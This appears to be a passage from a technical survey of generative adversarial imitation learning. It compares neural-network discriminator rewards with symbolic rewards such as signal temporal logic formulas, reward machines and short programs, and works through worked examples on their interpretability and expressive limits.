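# Interpretable and neural-network reward functions in generative adversarial imitation learning

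## Learning a reward from demonstrations, and the forms it can take

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, from recorded examples of an expert at work, without a hand-written goal. A classifier learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the robot's, and its score for how expert-like the robot's behaviour is serves as the reward. The robot learns by trial and error to increase that reward. In most versions the classifier is a neural network with thousands of weights, and people cannot tell what it rewards by reading them. Some researchers have therefore replaced the network with a logical formula, a small automaton or a short program, hoping that people can then see what the training rewards and perhaps correct it. "Symbolic reward" is a convenient name for all of these alternatives.

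### From demonstrations to a reward

At each time step a robot observes a state s, which might include its position and speed, and chooses an action a. Its policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, because each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay.

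In imitation learning, the agent starts without a reward function. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, and reserves the word "demonstration" for records that include the expert's actions as well as the states it visited. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the expert's action in each state. Santana (2025) explains in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* that this training covers only the states the expert visited. A small mistake takes the agent to an unfamiliar state, where it is likely to make a worse mistake.

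Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the demonstrations to look for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour would be the best available. Ordinary reinforcement learning on that reward then produces a policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as the difference between learning "how" the expert acts and learning "why". If somebody moves a wall, the reward may still apply even though the expert's exact path no longer works.

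Many algorithms of this kind are slow because they solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward. They also face an ambiguity that more computation can't remove, since many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) builds on an older result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the best policy unchanged. For example, a robot that carries a key to a door may earn a point only for opening the door, or it may also earn a little for every metre it gains on the way. The demonstrations look identical in both cases, but a person who read the two rewards would probably describe two different tasks.

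### The adversarial training loop

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) proposed learning the policy directly. Their argument uses the occupancy measure, ρ(s,a), which is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. They proved that inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning amounts to finding a policy whose occupancy measure is close to the expert's. The penalty that the designer places on candidate reward functions determines how closeness is measured.

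With no penalty at all the match must be exact. That is hopeless in practice, because a handful of demonstrations leaves most state-action pairs with a count of zero, and the robot would have to avoid every one of them. Suppose the designer instead admits only weighted sums of hand-picked features. The method then scales to large problems, but it fails to imitate whenever no such sum accounts for what the expert does. (Formulae and automata are restricted families too, so the same failure threatens any symbolic reward whose vocabulary is too small for the task.) GAIL's own penalty adapts to the data and leaves the family of functions almost unrestricted. It leads to this objective:

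```
min over π, max over D:

   E_expert[ log D(s,a) ]  +  E_π[ log(1 − D(s,a)) ]  −  λ H(π)
```

The discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. The first average runs over the expert's pairs and the second over the learner's. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets the weight of that term. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all but one of their tasks. For a fixed policy, the maximum value over all D equals, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical. Training the discriminator therefore estimates this divergence, and training the policy reduces it. The 2016 paper uses the opposite labels, with D high for the learner, but Santana notes that most modern implementations use the convention given here.

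In practice the two trainings alternate:

1. Run the current policy, usually in a simulator, and record the state-action pairs.
2. Label the expert's pairs 1 and the learner's pairs 0, and train D to predict the label. The loss is −log D(s,a) on an expert pair and −log(1 − D(s,a)) on a learner pair, so a confident mistake is expensive.
3. Hold D fixed and turn it into a reward, r(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)). This is near zero where D is near 0, and it grows without limit as D approaches 1.
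4. Improve the policy on that reward with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeping the change small.
5. Return to the first step with the new policy.

In Santana's illustration of one round, a learner's trajectory first scores 0.3. After the policy update, the next trajectory scores 0.7, and retraining the discriminator then lowers that trajectory's score to 0.5.

The reward therefore changes while the learner is training on it. For a given policy, the best possible discriminator outputs the expert's share of the visits to each state-action pair, ρ_expert / (ρ_expert + ρ_π). If the expert visits a pair three times as often as the learner, D is 0.75 and the reward is log 4, about 1.39. Once the learner visits the pair as often as the expert does, D is 0.5 and the reward is log 2, about 0.69. The reward for the same action in the same state has halved, although the task hasn't changed.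 Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, warn that the signal is specific to the current policy and can quickly become invalid if the policy changes too greedily. At perfect imitation D is 0.5 everywhere, which makes it hard to infer the task from the discriminator.

In the first GAIL experiments, in 2016, Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, using a discriminator with two hidden layers of 100 units each. On most of the harder physics tasks, the policies almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, though behavioural cloning needed fewer demonstrations on a reaching task. GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of simulated interaction, about as much as training the expert from the true reward. These early results do not show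 how well the method performs now. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis review six later adversarial methods, the most recent from 2024, and credit GAIL with inspiring this line of work.

### A discriminator built around a reward

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that they could take away after training and use in a changed environment. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), keeps the loop and fixes the shape of the discriminator:

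```
D(s,a) = exp(r(s,a)) / ( exp(r(s,a)) + π(a|s) )
```

Only r needs learning here, because the algorithm can look up the policy's own probability π(a|s) and insert it. Divide D by 1 − D and the denominators cancel, which leaves exp(r)/π. The logarithm of that ratio is what AIRL hands to the policy as its reward:

```
log D − log(1 − D) = r(s,a) − log π(a|s)
```

The term −log π(a|s) is large for improbable actions, so it keeps the policy from settling too early on one behavior. The term r is the part to keep.

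Extracting r does not determine which of the many equivalent rewards it is, so Fu and colleagues split it further, into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function g should represent the task's reward, while the h terms have exactly the form of the harmless addition described earlier and can account for it.

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL by matching the gradient of its discriminator to that of an established inverse-reinforcement-learning objective. Arenz and Neumann object that the two gradients agree only once the policy already reproduces the demonstrations perfectly. Their alternative derivation supports a stronger result than Fu and colleagues claimed. If the discriminator is optimal, any policy update that improves on the current reward also moves the policy closer to the expert, however large the update.

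None of this makes r legible. In AIRL it is still a neural network.

### One task, four rewards

Suppose a robot must fetch a key, then open a door. It observes its two coordinates, its distance k to the key and its distance d to the door, both in metres. Its action is a two-dimensional velocity. The robot picks up the key when it comes within a metre of it, and opens the door when it comes within a metre of the door with the key. The observation doesn't include whether the robot has the key.

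**As a neural network.** The reward is −log(1 − D(s,a)), where D is a network with six inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and a single output, for a total of 10,901 weights. Anyone can compute the reward at any point or plot it over the floor, but no particular weight represents the key. Because the inputs contain no history, the network must give the same reward for arriving at the door with or without the key. A designer can fix this by adding an input for whether the agent has the key, or by including the history in the inputs.

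**As a formula.** Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, who use an STL formula as the discriminator, build theirs from comparisons between a weighted sum of signals and a threshold, joined by "not", "and" and "or". To these they add two operators with time windows. "Eventually(a..b) φ", with the symbol ◇, is true at step t if φ holds on at least one step from t+a to t+b. "Always(a..b) φ", with the symbol □, is true if φ holds on every step of that window. With short windows, to keep the arithmetic small, the task becomes:

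```
eventually(0..2)( k ≤ 1  and  eventually(0..2)( d ≤ 1 ) )
```

The robot is within a metre of the key at some step from 0 to 2, and within a metre of the door no more than two steps later. A rule for the whole trip would use the "always" operator. For example, always(0..4)( h ≥ 0.5 ) requires the robot to stay at least half a metre from a stairwell, where h is its distance from the stairwell.

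A formula is true or false, and a learner needs something finer. Robustness supplies it, as a number that measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies the formula or violates it. Liu and colleagues take the notion from Donzé and Maler's work of 2010. The usual rules are short:

```
rob(x ≥ c, t)               =  x(t) − c
rob(x ≤ c, t)               =  c − x(t)
rob(not φ, t)               =  −rob(φ, t)
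rob(φ and ψ, t)             =  min( rob(φ, t), rob(ψ, t) )
rob(φ or ψ, t)              =  max( rob(φ, t), rob(ψ, t) )
rob(eventually(a..b) φ, t)  =  max of rob(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b
rob(always(a..b) φ, t)      =  min of rob(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b
```

Here is a robot that does the job in five observations:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k, distance to key | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
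| d, distance to door | 4.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

At step 2 the margin at the key is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The best margin at the door over steps 2 to 4 is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and "and" takes the smaller of the two, 0.3. The same calculation gives −2.0 at step 0 and −0.8 at step 1. The outer "eventually" takes the largest value, so the robustness of the trajectory is 0.3. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula, in this case with 30 centimetres to spare at the door, and a negative value means that it violates the formula. A robot that drives straight to the door and never comes closer than 2.5 metres to the key has a robustness of at most 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, however close it gets to the door. Zero is a borderline case, since a formula and its negation can both score zero.

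The reward can take the form of a **reward machine**, which *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines as a finite automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. It has a finite set of states U with a starting state u0, a set of terminal states F, a function that picks the next state from the current state and the events just observed, and a function that sets the reward. In the general version, each state outputs a reward function over the environment. In the simple version, which is enough here, each transition between the machine's states outputs a number. A separate labelling function turns what happens in the environment into events such as "key" and "door".

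| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u0, no key yet | key | u1 | 0 |
| u0, no key yet | anything else | u0 | 0 |
| u1, key in hand | door | end | 1 |
| u1, key in hand | anything else | u1 | 0 |

Toro Icarte and colleagues' running example has the same structure, with one extra way for the attempt to end. A robot fetches coffee and takes it to an office, but the attempt ends without reward if the robot breaks a decoration on the way. Both rewards are non-Markovian in the robot's observations, because the same step onto the door tile earns 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier. They become Markovian, meaning they depend only on the present, once the policy also receives the machine's state as input.

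**As code.** A program can carry the memory in a variable:

```
has_key = False          # reset at the start of each attempt

def reward(k, d):
    global has_key
    if k <= 1:
        has_key = True
    if has_key and d <= 1:
        return 1         # the attempt ends here
    return 0
```

The four forms are different rewards. The formula includes deadlines and a margin, but it needs the whole trajectory to produce a value. The machine and the program enforce order but not timing, and as written they give the robot no feedback until it succeeds. The network scores every step but does not account for order. The symbolic forms also depend on a vocabulary that someone supplied. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Saqur, Garg and Rudzicz, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns the automaton's structure for fetch-and-deliver tasks from demonstrations,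 but the algorithm is given the list of events and the labelling function, so some of what makes the result readable is not learned.

### Four senses of "interpretable"

Researchers disagree about what counts as interpretable. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis credit inverse reinforcement learning with "a deeper level of interpretability" because it recovers the expert's motive. Liu and colleagues write that the recovered reward is still hard to interpret. They can both be right, because "interpretable" can mean at least four things: that people can read a reward, predict behaviour from it, check it against a requirement, or edit it with the intended effect. A high score on a walking or navigation benchmark is not evidence that people can do any of these.

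A person can read a reward function if they can correctly say what it favours. Liu and colleagues argue that STL is easy to interpret because it is close to natural language. That is a reasonable guess, but their case studies are simulations, so they don't test whether people can read the formulas. Testing this would require showing people a formula, asking which of several trajectories satisfies it, and counting the correct answers. The same test could be used for plots of a neural reward.

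Predicting the robot's behaviour is harder, because someone may understand every symbol in the key-and-door formula and still be surprised by what the robot does. The formula allows the robot to bump into the door first and then go for the key. Robustness also grows with the margin by which the robot satisfies the formula, so a robot that maximises it will tend to drive right up to the key even when stopping a metre away would satisfy the formula. And training can stop well short of the best policy, so that even a perfect reading of the reward gives the wrong forecast. Showing that a reward is interpretable in this sense requires comparing people's forecasts with what trained robots then do.

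Checking a reward may not require a human reader. In the table for the reward machine, the only reward comes on a move out of u1, and only the event "key" leads into u1, so the machine never rewards an opened door without a key. An algorithm can apply the same reasoning to a machine too large for a person to check by eye, and formal results can establish which kinds of reward allow such a check. However, the proof covers only the reward as written. If a faulty camera reports a key that is not there, the proof is still valid, but the robot can be rewarded without having a key. The proof also doesn't show what the policy has learned.

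Testing whether a reward can be edited means changing one part, retraining, and checking whether the behaviour changes only in that respect. Liu and colleagues claim that their formulae can be edited this way, and a worked case study can show that it is possible. Finding out how often it succeeds, and whether it succeeds for anyone besides the designers, would take many edits by other people. An engineer can also edit a neural reward without understanding the network, for example by subtracting from the network's output a hand-written penalty for approaching the stairwell. Removing something the network has already learned to reward is much harder, because the engineer would first have to find it.

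## What each form of reward can express: formal results

GAIL's reward changes with the learner, so it would be odd to read it as the description of a task even if people could easily understand neural networks. A short calculation shows why.

### What the discriminator measures

The earlier formula for the best discriminator follows from looking at one state-action pair at a time. Let ρ_E and ρ_π be the occupancy measures of the expert and the learner, each scaled to add up to one. With the learner's policy fixed, a pair contributes this much to the objective that the discriminator maximises:

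```
ρ_E · log D  +  ρ_π · log(1 − D)
```

If D is free to take any value between 0 and 1 at each pair, every pair can be treated separately. The derivative with respect to D vanishes at one point:

```
ρ_E / D  −  ρ_π / (1 − D)  =  0      so      D = ρ_E / (ρ_E + ρ_π)
```

The second derivative is negative, so this is a maximum. Putting it into GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), gives:

```
r = log( 1 + ρ_E / ρ_π )
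```

The task affects this reward only through the expert's visits, and the learner's behavior affects it just as much. In a simple example that leaves out actions, a robot is always either at a shelf or in an aisle, and the expert spends 80% of its time at the shelf.

| Learner's time at shelf, in aisle | D at shelf | D in aisle | Reward at shelf | Reward in aisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 80% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
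| 90%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 80%, 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

When the learner overshoots and spends 90% of its time at the shelf, the aisle has the higher reward. A person who read the reward correctly at that moment would conclude that the robot belongs in the aisle. Once the learner matches the expert, the reward is the same everywhere and no longer shows where the robot should be.

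Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, note that GAIL does not aim to recover the true reward. They also show that a lot depends on how D is converted to a reward. When D is constant at 0.5, the usual −log(1 − D) gives a reward of 0.69 per step, while another common choice, log D, gives −0.69. In the simpler of their grid tasks, agents with the constant negative reward learned to finish the task without any demonstrations, because finishing ended the negative rewards.

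The positive version has the opposite fault, because it can encourage the agent to avoid finishing. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for the expert's action and zero for any other. One step from the goal, the agent can finish and collect a last R, or it can alternate between wrong and right actions forever. Alternating gives a discounted return of γR/(1 − γ²), which exceeds R when γ is above 0.618 and is about 50R at γ = 0.99. The expert's own behaviour can therefore be suboptimal even when the discriminator is perfect. Jena and colleagues recommend AIRL's version, log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign and removes the incentive to loop in this idealised case.

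Making a discriminator symbolic does not by itself remove its dependence on the learner. Suppose an early learner in the key-and-door task keeps scraping the walls, which the expert never does. The formula always(0..4)( w ≥ 0.2 ), where w is the distance to the nearest wall, then separates the two perfectly. It is short, legible and true of the expert, but it does not involve the key. If the learner stops scraping the walls, the formula no longer separates the two, and training has to find another. When the learner behaves exactly like the expert, no formula classifies better than a guess, so the classification loss does not favor a formula about the key over one about the walls.

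One advantage of a formula is that if it is true of every demonstration, it remains true of them whatever the learner does, so a designer could keep the formulas from successive rounds and join them with "and". But some neural rewards also keep information about the task. In AIRL, D = 0.5 forces exp(r) to equal π(a|s), so at perfect imitation r is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, which still varies from one action to another. Whether a reward keeps information about the task therefore doesn't depend on whether people can read it.

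### Two histories, one state

The reward function's inputs impose a more basic limit. In the key-and-door task, one robot can reach the door with the key and another without it, both at the same coordinates and velocity. If the reward depends only on the current state (coordinates and velocity) and action, it must give both robots the same reward for the same action.

An obvious patch is to pay the robot for visiting the key as well. Let the door pay 1 and end the attempt, and let every step spent near the key pay y. The door is four steps from the start, the key is three steps from the start, and the door is four steps from the key. With γ = 0.9:

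```
detour beats driving straight to the door:   γ³y + γ⁷ > γ⁴        so  y > 0.244
leaving the key beats staying beside it:     γ⁴ > γy / (1 − γ)    so  y < 0.073
```

No value of y does both, because any reward large enough to make the detour worthwhile also makes the robot stay beside the key for good.

A Markovian reward can, however, encode a fixed route by giving 1 for the prescribed action at each place and 0 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any policy that always takes the same action in the same state, some Markovian reward makes that policy optimal. A robot that follows such a route past the key and on to the door will succeed, but its reward doesn't depend on whether it has the key. If somebody moves the key, the robot receives the same reward for passing the empty spot, and a robot that starts beyond the key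 receives the maximum reward for reaching the door without it.

GAIL also cannot distinguish behaviours that have the same occupancy measure. Suppose an expert alternates between turning left and right at a junction, while a learner turns at random, with probabilities chosen so that the discounted frequencies of state-action pairs match. The best discriminator over these pairs then outputs 0.5 everywhere, so the imitation is perfect by GAIL's measure even though the learner has not learned to alternate.

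Memory fixes this, either as an added input or as the state of a reward machine. If nobody knows in advance what the robot has to remember, a recurrent discriminator is an alternative. At every step it updates a vector using the new observation and computes D from the result, so it can learn to record in the vector that the robot has been to the key. The policy needs access to this vector, just as it needs access to the reward machine's state. The machine represents the visit to the key by the difference between u0 and u1, but a recurrent network may not store it in one place where a person could find it.

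### What no Markovian reward can express

Reinforcement-learning researchers often assume the reward hypothesis, which holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward can capture any goal. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this hypothesis using three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* reports that Markovian rewards can express many, but not all, tasks of each kind. Abel and colleagues also provide polynomial-time algorithms that construct a suitable Markovian reward or correctly report that none exists.

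Some of the counterexamples seem to matter little. One, which *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) revisits, involves a strict preference between two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. No reward function can express this preference because the policies always collect identical rewards, but an observer couldn't distinguish their behavior either.

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example in which an agent alternates between two states and chooses action a or b in each. The paper proves that reward machines can induce an ordering of policies here that Markovian rewards cannot. Under a Markovian reward, a policy's total reward is one number for its action in the first state plus another for its action in the second, so the totals for aa and bb add up to the same amount as those for ab and ba. No Markovian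 reward can therefore rank both matching policies above both mismatched ones. A reward machine can do so by storing one action and giving a reward when the next one matches.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that the 2021 impossibility results apply only to rewards that are Markovian in the environment's own state space. A reward machine relaxes this restriction by enlarging the state. Another way is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some collection of rewards can always characterise a given set of deterministic policies, but it gives no algorithm for checking its general conditions.

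Skalse and Abate use the more demanding definition of a task, a ranking of all policies, because training on a hard problem seldom reaches the optimum, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly. They prove that when a designer has several objectives, a single Markovian reward can reproduce the desired ranking only if that ranking corresponds to a fixed weighted sum of the objectives. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out putting one objective strictly before another, maximising one subject to a minimum on another, or ranking policies by their worst score on any objective.

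No reward that is computed from each attempt and averaged over attempts can always rank policies by their worst average score across tasks. Suppose policy P scores 10 on cleaning and 0 on delivery, and policy Q scores 0 on cleaning and 10 on delivery. A third policy tosses a coin before each attempt to choose between P and Q, so it averages 5 on both tasks. Its worst score is 5, while P and Q each have a worst score of 0, so it should rank above both. But its average reward is halfway between those of P and Q, so it cannot be higher than both. This is true whether the reward is a formula, a machine, a program or a recurrent network, and however much memory it has.

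Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a preference for a certain 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. They prove that a Markovian reward cannot express this kind of risk aversion, in which a concave function is applied to the total return. Here, though, memory does help. If the state includes the total so far, and attempts are finite and undiscounted, the reward at each step can be the increase in a concave function of that total, such as its square root, so that the rewards add up to the function of the final total.

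Skalse and Abate also describe "modal" tasks, such as always being *able* to return to the start. A record of where the robot went does not establish whether it could have gone back, so giving the reward memory of the attempt is not enough. The reward would need a model of the environment.

These results limit what people can learn from a reward more than they limit what GAIL can imitate. An expert might judge a policy by the lower of its cleaning and delivery scores. GAIL can match this expert's occupancy measure, even though no single reward ranks policies as the expert would. The robot would then behave like the expert, but its reward would poorly describe what the expert cared about.

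### Machines, windows and networks

A reward machine's only memory is its current node, so the patterns of events it can detect are the regular languages, the sets of sequences that a finite automaton can recognise. These include "the key, then the door", "never the stairwell before the door", every third visit to a room, and an endless patrol of four rooms in order.

A machine with a fixed number of nodes cannot express tasks that require unlimited counting. Suppose a robot must deliver exactly as many parcels as it has collected, and the machine has n nodes. The robot can collect anywhere from 0 to n parcels, which gives n + 1 possible histories, so at least two of them must end in the same node. Call their parcel counts i and j, with i < j. After i deliveries the machine is again in the same node for both histories, so it cannot distinguish them, although the job is finished only in the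 first. A program can handle the task with a single integer variable. In practice a robot has limited room for parcels, and a machine with six nodes can track up to five of them. But a machine that tracks larger counts can have too many nodes for a person to read. Tracking two kinds of parcel, up to 100 of each, takes 101 × 101 = 10,201 nodes.

A temporal-logic formula with bounded windows depends on only a limited number of steps. The key-and-door formula nests one window of two steps inside another, so it depends on five observations, from step 0 to step 4. Two trajectories that agree on those five have the same robustness, whatever happens afterwards. The formula can express order, deadlines and margins, but it cannot require the robot to return the key eventually, with no deadline, or to keep patrolling forever. Wider windows would cover more steps, but any finite width leaves later steps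 out.

A finite automaton can give the same yes-or-no answers as any bounded formula if the labelling function outputs the truth values of the formula's comparisons, but it may take many more symbols to write down. Two comparisons have four combinations of truth values per step, so an automaton that stored five steps of them would have more than a thousand nodes, while the formula would fit on one line.

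Robustness adds a margin, which a simple reward machine lacks, but it combines margins by taking minima and maxima, so a larger margin in one place cannot compensate for a smaller one in another. The successful trajectory in the key-and-door example had a margin of 0.6 at the key and 0.3 at the door, for a robustness of 0.3. If the robot passes closer to the key and raises that margin to 0.8, the robustness is still 0.3.

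Without such grading, logic cannot express some tasks that even Markovian rewards can. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a relative of STL, describes sequences of events without clock times or margins. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* proves that Markovian rewards can induce some orderings of policies that LTL cannot, as well as the reverse. One reason for LTL's limit is that, in a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy either satisfies a formula or violates it, so a formula cannot strictly rank three such policies.

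Neural networks do best on tasks that need smooth trade-offs over many raw inputs. For example, a walking robot with twelve motors might need a reward equal to its speed minus a small multiple of the summed squares of the motor torques. A network can approximate this function directly from the speed and the twelve torques. A simple reward machine takes only labels as input, and splitting each torque into ten levels would give 10¹² combinations. An STL formula built from threshold comparisons would have to approximate the function piecewise.

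A program, on the other hand, can contain the exact expression in one line. But a person or an algorithm has to find that expression first, whereas gradient descent can adjust all of a network's weights a little at a time to reduce the loss. The forms can also be combined, for example by using a neural network as the reward function at each node of a general reward machine. People could then read the order of the stages but not what reward the robot receives within each stage.

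### When behaviour determines the machine

Even when a reward machine can express a task, it may not be recoverable from demonstrations, because an observer sees where the expert goes but not which node the expert's machine is in. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, worked out when the expert's behaviour is enough to recover the machine.

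The method infers that if the expert acts differently in the same state after two different sequences of events, those sequences must lead to different nodes. For example, an expert next to the door will open it if they have the key and turn back if they don't, so "key" and "no key" need separate nodes. Each such pair of sequences becomes a constraint. A satisfiability solver, which searches for yes-or-no assignments that meet a list of constraints, then looks for a machine with one node, then two, and so on until one satisfies them all. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then infers the rewards.

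By the theorem, if the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u nodes, sequences of up to |S|·u² events are enough to recover a machine that leads to the same optimal behaviour. In the proof, the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the environment, and this combined system has at most |S|·u² states. Any longer sequence must therefore repeat a state, and cutting out the loop leaves a shorter sequence that ends in the same state. For a patrol of four rooms on a grid of 16 cells, with a four-node machine, the bound is 256. In the experiment, sequences of length 6 sufficed, and the six solutions differed only in the names of the nodes.

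The algorithm relies on strong assumptions. It receives the labelling function, the environment's transition probabilities and an upper bound on the number of nodes. It assumes the expert is optimal for a reward that includes a bonus for randomness. It also needs the expert's exact action probabilities after every history up to the required length, which a robotics laboratory could not get from twenty recorded demonstrations.

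Some differences in reward do not affect the expert's behaviour, so even the full policy cannot reveal them. In a block-stacking example, the expert earns 1 at every step for ever after making two configurations in order, or a single 0.2 and then nothing if it passes through a forbidden configuration. Once either has happened, no action affects the reward, so the expert acts at random in both cases. With sequences of length 8 and up to four nodes, Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 machine structures consistent with the policy. With a limit of three nodes, the solver returned a single structure, apart from renaming, but success and failure then have to share a node. Preferring the smallest machine, though sensible in most respects, therefore hides the distinction between success and failure from anyone who reads the machine. The guarantee also covers only behaviour, so the reward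 values keep the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the labels are known. The solver assigns each state to an unnamed label while it builds the machine, and the same bound of |S|·u² now applies to the length of state sequences. On a 16-cell warehouse grid, where the expert carries items from a pickup cell to a drop-off cell and avoids a danger zone, the algorithm found the correct machine and the correct grouping of cells from histories of length 9. Again the solutions differed only in names. The names matter more here than before, because the algorithm outputs "label 3" rather than "danger zone", and someone has to work out from the map what label 3 stands for.

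Learning the labels takes a lot of data. On the patrol task, histories of length 9 produced more than 414 million pairs that must lead to different nodes, or about 25 gigabytes. An active version of the algorithm queries the expert on how they would act after selected histories, choosing those on which the remaining candidate machines are most evenly split. It needed 292,000 pairs and about half the running time. The active version requires an expert who can answer these queries, so recorded demonstrations are not enough. The 2026 paper points to later work on estimating the policy from samples when the labels are known, but describes its own method as a foundation that is still limited to discrete states and actions. Neither paper trains a machine adversarially, so the guarantees do not apply to a GAIL discriminator that is an automaton.

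### From a formula to a step-by-step reward

STL formulas are hard to use as rewards because robustness depends on a stretch of trajectory, while standard reinforcement-learning algorithms expect a reward that depends on the present state. For a short bounded formula, the designer can add the last few observations to the state, but this quickly becomes unmanageable with long or unbounded windows. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) gives a construction for the full language, including nested operators and unbounded windows.

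The method first translates the formula into an automaton with a clock. For example, the formula may require a robot to eventually reach a target region and, whenever it leaves the region after that, to return within one time unit. Each departure starts a new countdown, and several can run at once, so the automaton splits into copies, each with its own clock. All of the copies must end in an accepting state. Where the formula contains an "or", the learning agent chooses a branch as an extra action. The reward machine keeps a list of the copies, with a clock reading and a set of probabilities for each, and this list becomes part of the state. The probabilities come from treating each measurement as slightly noisy, so a robot barely inside the region receives less reward than one well inside it.

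At each step, the reward is a small constant r times the total probability assigned to "accepting" locations, where the requirement is satisfied so far. Future rewards are discounted by 1 − r in those locations, so a robot that always stays in them earns r + r(1 − r) + r(1 − r)² + ..., which sums to 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

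That guarantee is limited because a return of 1 requires the full reward at every step. This is possible for a task such as "never enter the stairwell", but in the key-and-door task the robot earns nothing until it has opened the door. The paper applies a discount factor of 1 − r² to each waiting step, so seven of them at r = 0.1 reduce the best possible return to about 0.93. For tasks like this, the theory establishes only that the expected return is a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

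The memory can also grow without limit, because the clock readings are real numbers and each new countdown may need its own entry. Bozkurt and colleagues cap the list at 50 entries and count anything beyond that as failure. In their simulations, their policies met a timed requirement far more reliably than policies with a recurrent network or a stacked history. However, those baselines were trained on a different reward, robustness itself, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the memory.

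The formula remains as legible as before, but the reward the robot receives at a given step is harder for a person to interpret because it now depends on up to 50 clocks and their probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues also wrote their formulas by hand. Their construction makes a known requirement usable for training, but it does not help find the requirement in demonstrations.

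## A temporal-logic formula as the discriminator: case studies in navigation and driving

Liu and colleagues look for the requirement in demonstrations by learning the STL formula that serves as their discriminator. To their knowledge, nobody had combined adversarial training with learning temporal-logic formulas and control policies. They tried the method on two simulated tasks, in which a wheeled robot visits regions of a map and a car approaches a crosswalk. Each run produced a formula of a few lines, short enough to check by hand against Liu and colleagues' interpretation of it. In both tasks, the formula permits behaviour that their interpretation rules out.

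### How a network learns a formula

Researchers were learning STL formulas from data before anyone used one in adversarial training. In the simplest version, a designer writes a template, for example that an engine's speed must settle below some value within some number of seconds, and an algorithm fills in the two numbers. Bombara and Belta (2021), in *Offline and Online Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Formulae Using Decision Trees*, also learn the formula's structure, and apply the result to anomalies at sea and faults in a car's powertrain. Such a formula sorts trajectories into good and bad, but does not by itself give a robot a policy. Liu and colleagues mention one attempt from 2018 to learn both a formula and a policy, which needed a fixed template and a human operator to intervene during learning.

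Liu and colleagues' own discriminator is an "inference network" that takes a whole trajectory as input and estimates the robustness of some STL formula on it. Each setting of the network's weights corresponds to a formula, so they can write the formula down after training and don't need to supply a template.

The estimate is a smooth approximation of the true robustness, because the minima and maxima in the exact definition complicate gradient-based training. At any moment the exact value depends on a single measurement, such as the robot's closest approach to a door, so the gradient ignores the others. But some smooth approximations can turn a violation into a success. A common substitute for the maximum of two margins r₁ and r₂ is (1/k)·log(exp(k·r₁) + exp(k·r₂)). With k = 5 and both margins at −0.1, the true maximum is −0.1, a violation, but the substitute gives +0.04, a success. Liu and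 colleagues use a network whose output always has the same sign as the exact robustness, so the same trajectories pass under the network as under the written formula.

Training minimises this loss:

```
average of max( 0, ε − l·r )   +   β₁ · complexity   −   β₂ · ε
```

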